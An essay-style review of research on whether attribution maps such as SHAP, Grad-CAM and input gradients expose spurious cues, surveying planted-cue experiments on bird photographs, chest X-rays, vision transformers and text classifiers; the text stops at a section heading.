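# Do attribution methods reveal spurious cues the investigator does not already know about?

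## The question and the background it needs

An attribution method scores each part of a model's input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it contributed to the model's output. The scores for one input make up an attribution map, usually shown as a heatmap over the image or as highlighted words. Engineers and researchers read these maps to check whether a model has learned its task or relies on a spurious cue, a feature of the data that merely accompanies the right answer. It is much less clear whether the maps reveal spurious cues that nobody has thought to look for.

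*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an engineer who receives a trained neural network that a hospital will use to detect knee arthritis in X-rays. The network relies on a hospital tag in the images, but she does not know this. Can she discover the defect using only explanations of the model's outputs?

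If she already suspected the tag, she would hardly need a heatmap, because she could compare the predictions for the same X-rays with and without the tag. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make this point with a similar case, a cancer center that stamps a small timestamp on its images. They add that for almost any dataset, nobody can realistically anticipate every such artifact, which is why people use attribution maps. So the maps would be most valuable when the investigator does not know what to test.

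### Spurious cues and reliance

The tag is a spurious cue, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the data but has no proper connection to the task. More formally, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation between the label and a feature as spurious, however strong it is, if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Some of these correlations exist in the world, as when waterbirds tend to appear in front of water. Others come from data collection, as when only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature.

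Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task, not on the pixels themselves. In the survey's example, if the task were to sort birds by habitat, the background would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious. A heatmap doesn't show whether a feature is spurious, so someone who knows the task has to judge that.

A cue in the data does no harm unless the model relies on it, meaning that the cue changes the model's output. An experimenter can show reliance by adding, removing or altering the cue. Adebayo and colleagues measure it with a spurious score. In one of their tasks, estimating age from hand X-rays, a tag in the image predicts the class "pre-puberty" in the training data, so that is the aligned class. They take images without the tag that the model does not already put in the aligned class, and add the tag. The score is their estimate of how often the prediction then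 switches to the aligned class. A model that scores above 0.85 counts as reliant. A clean model, used for comparison, must score below 0.1 for every class and every cue they test.

### How the attribution methods work

Eight methods recur in this research. The simplest is the input gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score for class $c$ is $S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$ and the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image $I_0$ a linear function approximates it, with weights

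$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

The map displays the size of these derivatives. It marks the pixels where the smallest change would move the score most.

Such maps look noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the derivative can swing sharply between two images that look identical to a person, so they average the gradient map $M_c$ over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

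$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{1}^{n} M_c\bigl(x + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)\bigr).$$

The result is easier to look at, but it may not be more faithful to the model. Zhou and colleagues remark that it is unclear why a correct map should be smooth.

Gradients also have trouble with saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Between $x=0$ and $x=2$ the output rises from 0 to 1, but at $x=2$ the function is flat, so the gradient gives the only input no credit. Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ (for images, usually a black picture) to the actual input:

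$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The scores then sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. However, the factor in front means that a pixel as black as the baseline always scores zero. Smilkov and colleagues describe the same defect in maps that multiply gradients by pixel values. If black counts as zero, such a map never highlights a black ball on a white background. A cue printed in black would also score zero.

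*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation, which changes the backward pass that computes the gradient. Each ReLU unit passes the signal back only where both the unit's input and the signal from the layer above are positive. This produces sharp images, but they no longer show a true gradient.

Grad-CAM uses a late layer of an image network, where units respond to larger structures but still roughly preserve their location. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) average the gradient of the score for class $c$ over each of the layer's feature maps $A^k$ to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, then compute the heatmap $\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\bigr)$. The heatmap is specific to the chosen class but coarse, with 14 by 14 cells for the standard networks they used.

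Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. As *What is relevant in a text document?* explains, the relevance in every layer has to add up to the score for the chosen class, so at the input $f_c(x) = \sum_i R_i$. A part of the input can count for the class or against it.

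LIME and SHAP can treat the model as a black box. They hide parts of the input and watch what happens. In LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, the parts are words or super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The method removes random subsets of them, records the model's outputs $f(z)$, and fits a simple linear model $g$ that minimizes

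$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2,$$

where $z'$ lists which parts are present and $\pi_x$ gives more weight to versions close to the original. The weights in $g$ are the attribution scores.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. A feature's score is the change in output when it joins a set $S$ of other features, averaged over all the orders in which the features $F$ could arrive:

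$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\}) - f(S)\bigr].$$

Here $f(S)$ is the output to expect when only the features in $S$ are known. Exact computation is expensive, so in practice SHAP approximates.

These methods define "contribution" differently, but they all assign scores to places in an image or words in a text. The reader has to work out what it is about the place that matters.

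### Why researchers doubted the demonstrations

Several of the papers that introduced these methods also used them to expose a cue. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME highlighted words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses on 250 search-engine images of each. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and 78% of the doctors in the images turned out to be men and 93% of the nurses women. After they balanced the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Two even better-known examples are a classifier that recognized wolves by the snow behind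 them and one that recognized horses by a watermark.

On the other side, Adebayo and colleagues cite five studies in which practitioners or researchers struggled to use explanations to find spurious cues or other faults. In one, users had difficulty spotting a housing-price model's mistakes even though the model was linear and they could see its coefficients. In another, LRP maps somewhat improved people's understanding of an image classifier but did little to help them predict what it would do with new images.

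Adebayo and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the successes often involved cues that somebody already knew or suspected, while the failures came when the cue was unexpected. That seems plausible for at least one of the demonstrations, since anyone who trains a network on doctors and nurses has probably thought about gender. The newsgroup headers fit this explanation less well, because nothing about religion would lead someone to suspect the word "Posting".

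### Planting a cue

Researchers test whether attribution methods reveal spurious cues by adding a cue to a dataset, training a model on it, and checking whether the attribution maps highlight the cue. They add the cue themselves because ordinary data cannot answer the question. When a map highlights something odd, either the model or the method may be at fault, and Sundararajan and colleagues found no empirical test that could reliably tell which. Even when nothing odd is highlighted, there may still be a cue that the map doesn't show.

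It is not enough for the cue to match the label, because the model might solve the task properly and ignore it. Zhou and colleagues examined an earlier dataset of dogs and birds in which the background predicted the animal perfectly, and found that a model could reach high accuracy from the background alone or from the animal alone. Their own design closes off the second route. For a task with two classes it has two steps:

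1. They keep each original label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original content can then expect an accuracy of at most $\max(r, 1-r)$, which is chance when $r = 0.5$.
2. They alter the images according to the new labels, for instance by putting a watermark on every image in the positive class.

A model that clearly exceeds the limit must be using the watermark, and since the experimenters know where the watermark goes, they know where the attribution should fall. The model can also use the *absence* of a watermark as evidence for the negative class, so on an unmarked image it is correct to highlight the place where the watermark would have been. Instead of flipping labels, Adebayo and colleagues add the cue to one class and then use the spurious score to confirm that the model relies on it.

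Both designs give certainty about the model, but they require the experimenter to know the cue. To learn anything about unknown cues, an experiment must somehow recreate the investigator's ignorance, and published studies do this in ways that are easy to confuse.

### Three meanings of "unknown"

In the plainest sense, which is the one that matters for an audit, a cue is unknown when the investigator has no hypothesis about it. The engineer with the knee X-rays doesn't have one about the tag, though she may well have tagged images in front of her and an attribution map that marks the tag.

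A cue can also be unknown because none of the inputs the investigator inspects contains it. Adebayo and colleagues use this definition in one of their measurements, which compares explanations only on inputs without the cue. This condition is much harsher, and it is less realistic for common cues. Someone who reads ten randomly chosen training posts from the newsgroup data has about a 92% chance of seeing the word "Posting". For a cue that appears in one example out of a hundred, the chance is about 10%. The chance is zero if the investigator samples from a source where the cue never occurs, such as a different hospital.

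Finally, a cue may be present in the input but impossible to recognize in a heatmap. The cues that Adebayo and colleagues plant in images include a blurred background as well as more visible ones, such as a tag and a pattern of stripes. A heatmap could correctly mark the blurred background and still leave the reader thinking that the scenery matters, rather than the blur. Some methods cannot represent certain cues at all. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME cannot use the presence or absence of super-pixels to explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. These limits matter because, as Zhou and colleagues observe, people most need help with the less visible artifacts.

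### What a discovery requires

Adebayo and colleagues describe what a practitioner would have to do to catch a cue with attribution maps. Their account comes down to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. At least one of the inspected inputs contains the cue.
2. The map explains an output class that the cue affects.
3. The map marks the cue.
4. The investigator recognizes what the map marks as illegitimate.

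The condition about the class is probably the easiest to meet. If a model relies strongly on a cue, the cue pushes the prediction toward the aligned class, and an investigator would naturally ask for a map of the predicted class. Recognizing the cue looks harder. A hospital tag in a knee X-ray is clearly out of place once someone notices it, but a face is a reasonable thing for a map to highlight in a picture of a doctor, and the map doesn't help the investigator get from "face" to "gender". Adebayo and colleagues also allow for another route, where the practitioner sees only inputs without the cue and notices that something is wrong with their maps.

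Each study design tests only some of the four conditions. Planted-cue tests on images and text usually supply the right class and an input that contains the cue, so they mainly test whether the attribution map marks the cue. Comparisons of reliant and clean models on cue-free inputs test whether explanations reveal the reliance when the cue is absent. Automatic detectors do some of the noticing for the investigator. Controls for false alarms check whether explanations suggest reliance on cues the model does not use, and so whether a marked cue is good evidence of reliance. Studies with blinded participants, who are not told which cues to look for, come closest to testing recognition. Discoveries in real datasets meet all four conditions, but a record of discoveries leaves out the searches that found nothing.

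## Image tests in which the experimenter knows the planted cue

Tests with known cues can rule out an attribution method. If a model relies on a watermark at a known place in the image and the attribution map fails to mark it, there is little reason to trust the method with a cue that nobody has thought of. A good result is weaker evidence, because the experimenter already knows what the cue is, while someone auditing a model would have to identify it from the map.

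Two of the most direct tests on images led to opposite conclusions, though the studies agree more than those conclusions suggest. Zhou and colleagues planted artifacts in photographs of birds and came to doubt that attribution maps can detect spurious cues. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, planted artifacts in chest X-rays and concluded that SHAP can "reliably identify faulty model behavior". The two studies used different cues and judged the maps by different standards.

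### How much of the map should fall on the cue

When each image keeps its original label only with probability $r$, an accuracy clearly above $\max(r, 1-r)$ shows that the model uses the planted alteration. To score a map, Zhou and colleagues also need to know where the alteration is. They call the pixels that it can change its effective region, and if different classes get different alterations, they take all the regions together. For a map that gives pixel $i$ the score $s_i$, the share of attribution inside a region $F$ is

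$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_{i=1}^{D} |s_i|},$$

where $D$ is the number of pixels. A map with random scores would get an Attr% roughly equal to the fraction of the image that the region covers, so that fraction is the baseline.

At $r = 0.5$, an experimenter might take 1,000 photographs each of two similar species of tern, assign every label by coin toss, and stamp a watermark on the photographs labeled positive, always somewhere inside the same rectangle, which covers 10% of the image. The bird then carries no information about the label, so a model that ignores the watermark should get half of the test images right. If the trained model gets 98% right, it must be using the rectangle, because the chance of getting even 95% of 200 test images right by guessing is about $10^{-44}$. A correct map should therefore have an Attr% close to 1. A map that puts 30% of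 its attribution in the rectangle is at three times the baseline, but it still puts 70% on pixels that carry no information about the label.

At higher values of $r$ the bird becomes informative again and may deserve some of the credit. Zhou and colleagues use the Shapley value to work out how much. Let $a(F)$ be the accuracy that the model can expect from the features $F$ alone. For a nearly perfect model, $a$ is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the altered pixels $F_M$, 1 with everything, and at most $r$ with the original content $F_O$. The Shapley value averages what the altered pixels add when they come first and when they come second:

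$$v(F_M) = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - a(F_O))\bigr] \ge \tfrac{1}{2}(1.5 - r).$$

The total accuracy gain to divide is 0.5, so the altered pixels should get a share of the attribution of at least $1.5 - r$. That minimum is 100% at $r = 0.5$, 70% at $r = 0.8$, and 50% at $r = 1$, when the experimenter flips no labels.

### The results on bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues wanted to imitate a model that seems superhuman at a hard task until someone finds the artifact behind its success. They collected 1,200 Flickr photographs for each of several easily confused bird species and trained a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, from scratch. They used five image alterations that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident, and later varied how visible each one was.

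| Alteration | What it does to the image | Least to most visible version |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | Blurs everything outside a central circle | Blur width of 2 to 10 pixels |
| Brightness | Darkens the center | 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Hue | Shifts the colors in a vertical stripe | 0.05 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Pixel noise | Replaces random pixels in a vertical stripe | 2% to 10% of the pixels |
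| Watermark | Prints "IMG" and four random digits somewhere in a rectangle | Font size of 7 to 15 pixels |

The experimenters tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. For the main experiment they trained 100 models at $r = 0.5$, each on a random pair of similar species with a random alteration. They scored the maps for the 70% of models that exceeded 95% test accuracy.

None of the methods consistently came close to an Attr% of 1. SHAP did best. On average, it put 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image, about halfway between a random map and a correct one. Its score also depended strongly on the type of alteration, so Zhou and colleagues would hesitate to trust it on real data, where nobody knows what type of artifact to expect.

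They then checked whether the maps follow changes in the model's reliance on the alteration. As a model's accuracy climbs during training at $r = 0.5$, it must be using the alteration more, so Attr% should rise too. It rose consistently only for SHAP on watermarks. In another 120 runs they raised $r$ from 0.5 to 1. SHAP's Attr% on watermarks again fell as expected as the bird became more informative. The input gradient's Attr% stayed near the permitted range for watermarks, but only on images that had one. They saw no such trend with the other alterations, even for SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

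The results on visibility are probably the most discouraging for an audit. If a model relies fully on an alteration, how easily a person can see it shouldn't affect the attribution map. SHAP marked larger watermarks better than smaller ones, the other combinations showed no consistent trend, and no method reliably detected the less visible alterations. But an investigator might find a large watermark just by looking through the photographs.

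### When the missing cue is the evidence

The maps often marked the presence of a watermark better than its absence. Zhou and colleagues think that the model checks for the watermark and predicts the negative class if there is none, which leaves no particular place to highlight. LIME has a further problem, because it can measure a watermark's effect by hiding it, but hiding patches of an unmarked image will almost never create a watermark.

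In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish sheep from cows, using training images with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep images only. On test images without the square, the model often mistook sheep for cows. A Grad-CAM map for one of these mistakes mainly highlighted the sheep. Someone reading the map might conclude that this particular sheep is hard to classify, when the missing square caused the error.

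Bacha and George consider this inevitable for any method that uses only the test image. Their alternative finds the training images whose effect on the model's parameters is most similar to that of the test image, then computes which pixels in those images account for the similarity. For the misclassified sheep, it found a training image of another sheep and marked the red square.

A classroom experiment in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) suggests that this failure is not inevitable. The experiment adds a white 5-by-5-pixel marker to the top left corner of every training image of an automobile. The trained model gets 98% of marked test images right but only 63% of unmarked ones. On marked images, the peak of the attribution map falls inside the marker's square 96% of the time for the input gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. On unmarked images, the peak falls inside the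 same square 56% and 92% of the time, respectively. So Grad-CAM can highlight the place where a cue would have been, at least when the cue always sits in the same corner. Bacha and George's cue also always sat in the same corner, and they show the Grad-CAM map for only one image, so it is hard to say how typical their failure is.

### Chest X-rays with a tag, lines or an occlusion

Sun and colleagues used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays, and a single diagnosis, cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart). They modeled their cues on artifacts that occur in real X-rays: a hospital tag in the lower left corner, bright vertical lines like those that foreign material in the equipment can cause, and an oblique occlusion across the lower part of the image. For each cue, they trained classifiers with 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive images contaminated, and they never added the cue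 to a negative image. The test images contained the cue in the same proportion, so accuracy could not be used to detect the problem. It rose as contamination increased and was almost perfect at 100%.

They didn't flip any labels, so a classifier could use the heart and the cue together. To make sure the cue mattered, they scored only images whose predicted class changed when they added or removed the cue, up to 100 images per evaluation. At 100% contamination, some evaluations had no such images, so those scores are missing.

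They scored the explanations in two ways. The first, confounder sensitivity, is the fraction of the cue's pixels that are among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution, so the best score is 1. The second is the correlation between the maps for the same X-ray with and without the cue. The cue changes the prediction, so it should also change the map, and a low correlation is better.

The researchers applied five of the explanation methods to an ordinary ResNet-50: Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and Gifsplanation, which generates a version of the image that the classifier would put in the opposite class. They compared these with Attri-Net, a classifier from their own research group that computes its prediction directly from an attribution map.

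SHAP and Attri-Net came closest to the ideal of high sensitivity and low correlation. SHAP did extremely well on the tags but noticeably worse on the vertical lines. Sun and colleagues explain the difference by noting that SHAP scores super-pixels, and a small tag is likely to fit completely inside one. In their example images, only Attri-Net showed the lines in a form a person could interpret. The gradient-based methods did poorly. Guided Backpropagation gave the cue similar scores whether or not it had appeared in the training data, so a high score is very weak evidence that the classifier relies on the cue.

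I would therefore read "reliably" narrowly.

 SHAP had trouble with one of only three cues, and the cue it handled best was the small, compact tag.

### A class-level explanation that spelled out the tag

All the maps so far explain one image at a time. Attri-Net can also explain a whole class, and Sun, Woerner and colleagues (2024), in *Attri-Net*, tested whether this exposes a planted cue. For each disease $c$, a generator network produces a map $M_c(x)$ that, when added to the X-ray $x$, should make it look like an X-ray without the disease. A simple logistic regression then makes the diagnosis from a coarse version $S(M_c(x))$ of that map:

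$$p(y_c \mid x) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i,j} w^{(c)}_{ij}\, S(M_c(x))_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The regression's only input is the map, so any cue that affects the diagnosis must be encoded there. During training, Attri-Net also learns two average maps for each disease, one for positive images and one for negative images. These averages, called class centers, and the weights $w$ form the class-level explanation.

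The researchers stamped the text "CXR-ROOM1" on half of the CheXpert images with cardiomegaly and trained Attri-Net on the modified dataset. The text was legible in the positive class center for cardiomegaly, and 74.7% of its pixels were among the top 10%. They then retrained the model with a penalty for attribution outside the middle of the image. The text disappeared from the class center, and the figure fell to 0.2%.

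Faint traces of the text also appeared in the class centers for edema, although the researchers had stamped only images with cardiomegaly. They suggest that the tag predicts both conditions because the two tend to occur together. This is the closest thing to a discovery in these experiments, but the researchers already knew what the text looked like.

Chest X-rays show the same anatomy in roughly the same position, so an average map can preserve a tag that never moves, but it would probably blur a watermark with random digits in a random place, like the one in the bird photographs. Attri-Net also replaces an ordinary classifier and can't inspect an existing one. An engineer who receives a finished network from a hospital would have to train a new model, which might not rely on the same cues. The researchers ran this test only on Attri-Net, so it doesn't show how well class-level summaries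 of other methods would perform.

### Why the conclusions differ

The two studies more or less agree on similar cues. In both, SHAP did best on a small piece of text, which was a watermark in the bird images and a tag in the X-rays, and did worse on diffuse or elongated cues. Zhou and colleagues included more of these difficult cues and gave more weight to the failures.

The scoring rules can also disagree. Suppose a tag covers 2% of an image, and a map puts 20% of its attribution on the tag and spreads the rest evenly. Each pixel of the tag then scores about twelve times as high as a pixel elsewhere. The map gets a perfect confounder sensitivity of 1 but an Attr% of only 20%. For an audit, confounder sensitivity seems the more accurate score here, because a reader would easily notice the tag. But it becomes the stricter score when the cue is large. If a cue covers 40% of the image, at most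 a quarter of its pixels can be in the top tenth, so even a perfect map can't score above 0.25.

Each rule makes sense for its own data. In the X-rays, attribution outside the tag may be correct because the heart is still informative, so Sun and colleagues don't penalize it. With random labels, the bird can't be informative, so attribution on it is a mistake.

Zhou and colleagues used a gradient-based version of SHAP that scores individual pixels, whereas Sun and colleagues used a version that hides groups of neighboring pixels. Neither paper tested both, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference in their results is due to the algorithm.

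A method's ranking can also depend on settings that many users never think about. In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) trained models to switch to a chosen class whenever a trigger pattern appears. They used the trigger as the known cue to test nine attribution methods, not including SHAP or LIME. Gradient methods consistently found the trigger better when the researchers ignored the sign of the scores, while the sign made little difference for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did better when applied to the predicted probability, while methods like Integrated Gradients did better with the raw score before the model converts it to a probability.

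A summary over many images may also reveal a cue that is easy to overlook in single maps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) collects the attribution for each kind of image segment in a table. These tables exposed shortcuts that occurred in only a small fraction of the images, though someone still has to recognize the suspicious row.

### What the experimenters already knew

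In both studies, the experimenters use their knowledge of the cue at almost every step. They know which pixels to score, so a program can check whether the maps highlight the cue. Sun and colleagues also select X-rays on which the cue changes the prediction. An auditor can't do that for an unknown cue, because it requires adding or removing the cue. In a random sample, images with the cue may get the same prediction without it, and their maps may reveal less.

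A high score also does not show that a reader would recognize the cue. The legible "CXR-ROOM1" is easy to recognize, but a blurred background is much harder. Both X-ray papers call for experiments with people.

### Vision transformers

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks. Many newer image models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them using a mechanism called attention. No one appears to have repeated the full bird or X-ray experiment on vision transformers.

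The closest test is in *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a separate network that learns to produce attribution maps. The researchers trained a vision transformer for one more pass through ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, with a small white circle in every training image of sunglasses. Accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100%. The explaining network had learned from the original transformer, and its first map highlighted ordinary features of sunglasses. The map shifted toward the circle only when the researchers adjusted it using the altered model, in up to five steps. This result is encouraging for the adjusted maps, but the test covers only one conspicuous cue. It also shows that an explaining network trained on an earlier version of a model can miss a cue the model learned later.

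The older results may not carry over to transformers. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably hold for transformers. They used natural images without planted cues, so their results concern the general quality of the maps. Grad-CAM was designed for the feature maps of convolutional networks, so it must be adapted for transformers. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that use it or a close relative on transformers and found that most don't fully explain how they adapted it, so two papers that report "Grad-CAM" may have computed different things.

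The question is much harder to answer without a planted cue, as a study of real X-rays shows. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) studied a transformer with 144 attention heads, the components that direct its attention, and found one that concentrated on the top left corner in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. The corner often contains printed text, and when they painted over it, attention tended to move toward the lungs. They then disabled the head in a version of the model trained to diagnose chest diseases. This changed 4.9% of the predictions for X-rays where the head had focused on the corner and 5.2% for the others, so there was no sign of an effect specific to the text. Disabling three such heads also showed no sign of one.

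Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the model stores the shortcut in many places and that tests of its output can't detect it. Their evidence also fits the simpler explanation that the diagnoses don't depend on the text. The attention head already focused on the corner in a model trained only on ImageNet, before any training on X-rays, so that focus can't have come from a link between text and disease. Painting over the text and comparing the diagnoses, not just the attention, would test more directly whether the model relies on the text.

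## Text tests with planted words and word patterns

Attribution methods often disagree about which words matter, even though text should suit them better than images do, because a reader can name a highlighted word but not a highlighted patch of pixels. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four attribution maps for the same movie-review sentence and classifier. The word "eastwood" scores highest in one map, lowest in two and in between in the fourth. Someone who suspects that the classifier relies on famous names could use these maps to argue either way.

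Researchers have tried to settle such disagreements by planting words in the training data. Most of their evidence comes from two kinds of network, LSTMs and BERT. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is an early transformer with about 110 million parameters in its standard version. There is much less evidence about the large language models that have since replaced both for most purposes.

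### Three kinds of planted cue

Bastings and colleagues built their cues from made-up tokens that never occur in the original data (a token is a word or a piece of one):

- **Single token.** The token "#0" anywhere in the text means class 0, and "#1" means class 1.
- **Token in context.** "#0" and "#1" determine the class only if another made-up token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both "#0" and "#1" are in the text, and whichever comes first determines the class.

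The two-token cues imitate a real problem. Many movie reviews on IMDB contain a rating like "3 out of 10", and BERT classifiers learn to largely ignore the rest of such a review. The "3" alone doesn't predict a negative review, and neither do the same words scattered across the text.

The researchers used three datasets. SST2 has movie-review sentences of about 20 tokens, IMDB has full reviews about ten times as long, and Toxicity has Wikipedia comments, 9% of them toxic. They copied some examples from each dataset, inserted the cue into the copies at random positions, and set their labels to match the cue. Adding these copies made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token cues, they also scattered single made-up tokens through some original examples without changing the labels.

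To check for reliance on the cue, they tested the models on texts that all contained it and where the cue determined the label. The models trained with the cue scored between 99.7% and 100%, while models of the same design trained on the original data scored 50%. On ordinary test data, the reliant models lost no more than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a developer who looked only at that accuracy would have had no reason for concern.

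### Scoring a ranking of words

An attribution map ranks the tokens of a text, so Bastings and colleagues score the ranking in two ways. If the cue has $k$ tokens, precision@k is the share of them that appear in the top $k$, averaged over the test texts $D$:

$$p@k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{|\mathrm{top}_k(x) \cap C(x)|}{k},$$

where $C(x)$ is the set of cue tokens in text $x$. Mean rank is how far down the ranking one has to go, on average, to find all the cue tokens.

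Suppose a 20-token review contains the ordered pair. One map ranks the two tokens first and third, and another ranks them first and eighteenth. Both maps have a precision@2 of 0.5, but the first has a rank of 3 and the second has a rank of 18. A reader who looks at the five brightest words sees both tokens in the first map but only one in the second. If she sees only "#0" and adds it alone to other texts, the predictions shouldn't change much, and she may wrongly conclude that the token is harmless.

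### The best method depends on the network and the cue

Each token enters the network as a vector of several hundred numbers, so its gradient is also a vector, which the method must reduce to one score. The gradient L2 norm is the length of the gradient, $\lVert\nabla_{x_i} f_c\rVert_2$. Gradient-times-input is the dot product of the gradient and the token's vector, $\nabla_{x_i} f_c \cdot x_i$. The table gives the range of precision@k across the three datasets. A random ranking has a precision@k of about 0.1 at most.

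| Method | Network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm | LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient L2 norm | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient-times-input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Gradient-times-input | BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients* | LSTM | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
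| Integrated Gradients* | BERT | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | BERT | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

*With a baseline of zeros for the LSTM and of mask tokens for BERT.

The gradient L2 norm is clearly the best method on BERT, where it reaches 0.99 or more in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and cue. On the LSTM it scores about 0.5 in six of the nine, the score a method would get by always finding only one of two tokens. Gradient-times-input, by contrast, finds every single-token cue in the LSTM but never exceeds 0.59 on BERT.

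Even on the LSTM, a method that finds single-token cues does not reliably find pairs. In the IMDB reviews, the precision of gradient-times-input falls from 1.00 for a single token to 0.35 for a token in context. A reader following its ranking would have to check 212 tokens on average to find both parts of the token-in-context cue, compared with 161 for a random ranking.

Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient vector, instead of taking the vector's length, lowers precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so the small differences may be due to chance, but the contrast between BERT and the LSTM recurs across datasets and cues. They suspect that BERT's gradients are less noisy than the LSTM's because BERT's residual connections let signals skip layers.

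The right method depends on the network and the kind of cue, and an investigator auditing a model usually knows the first but not the second. If she tested methods on an LSTM with single planted words, she might choose gradient-times-input for its perfect record there and then miss half of a two-word cue. The procedure that Bastings and colleagues recommend starts with deciding what type of cue to look for, so the investigator must still guess the type in advance, though she doesn't need to know the cue itself.

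On BERT, the investigator would not have to choose among the three types, because the gradient norm works well for all of them. She would still be assuming that the cue consists of a few particular tokens.

### Attention weights and rationales

Text classifiers with attention give each word a weight that determines how much it contributes to the network's summary of the text, so these weights can look like attribution scores. Zhou and colleagues tested whether they work that way on 12,000 beer reviews. They assigned the labels at random, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in the reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with attention reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles.

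The articles were 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% across 11 training runs. It may be this low because the LSTM mixes information from neighboring words before it applies attention, so it can pick up "the" from the noun that follows. The weights might then correctly show where the network reads the information and still be useless for finding the cue.

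Rationale models did better. They first select some of the words and then classify the text from that selection alone, so the unselected words can't directly affect the classification. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions, and both selected the articles almost perfectly, except that one tended to take the first few words of the review when it could select only very few.

In a harder version of the test, the articles in one half of each review still matched the label, but those in the other half were all "a" or all "the" at random. The rationales again consisted almost entirely of articles, but they included some uninformative ones and missed some informative ones, especially in the version trained by reinforcement learning. I think this is a fairly mild failure for an audit, since the selection still leads the reader to articles. But like Attri-Net, a rationale model can't explain a classifier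 that already exists.

Attention was erratic on these reviews. In one run it fell only on the informative articles, but the pattern did not persist when the researchers retrained the model. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points.

### Tracing a mistake back to the training data

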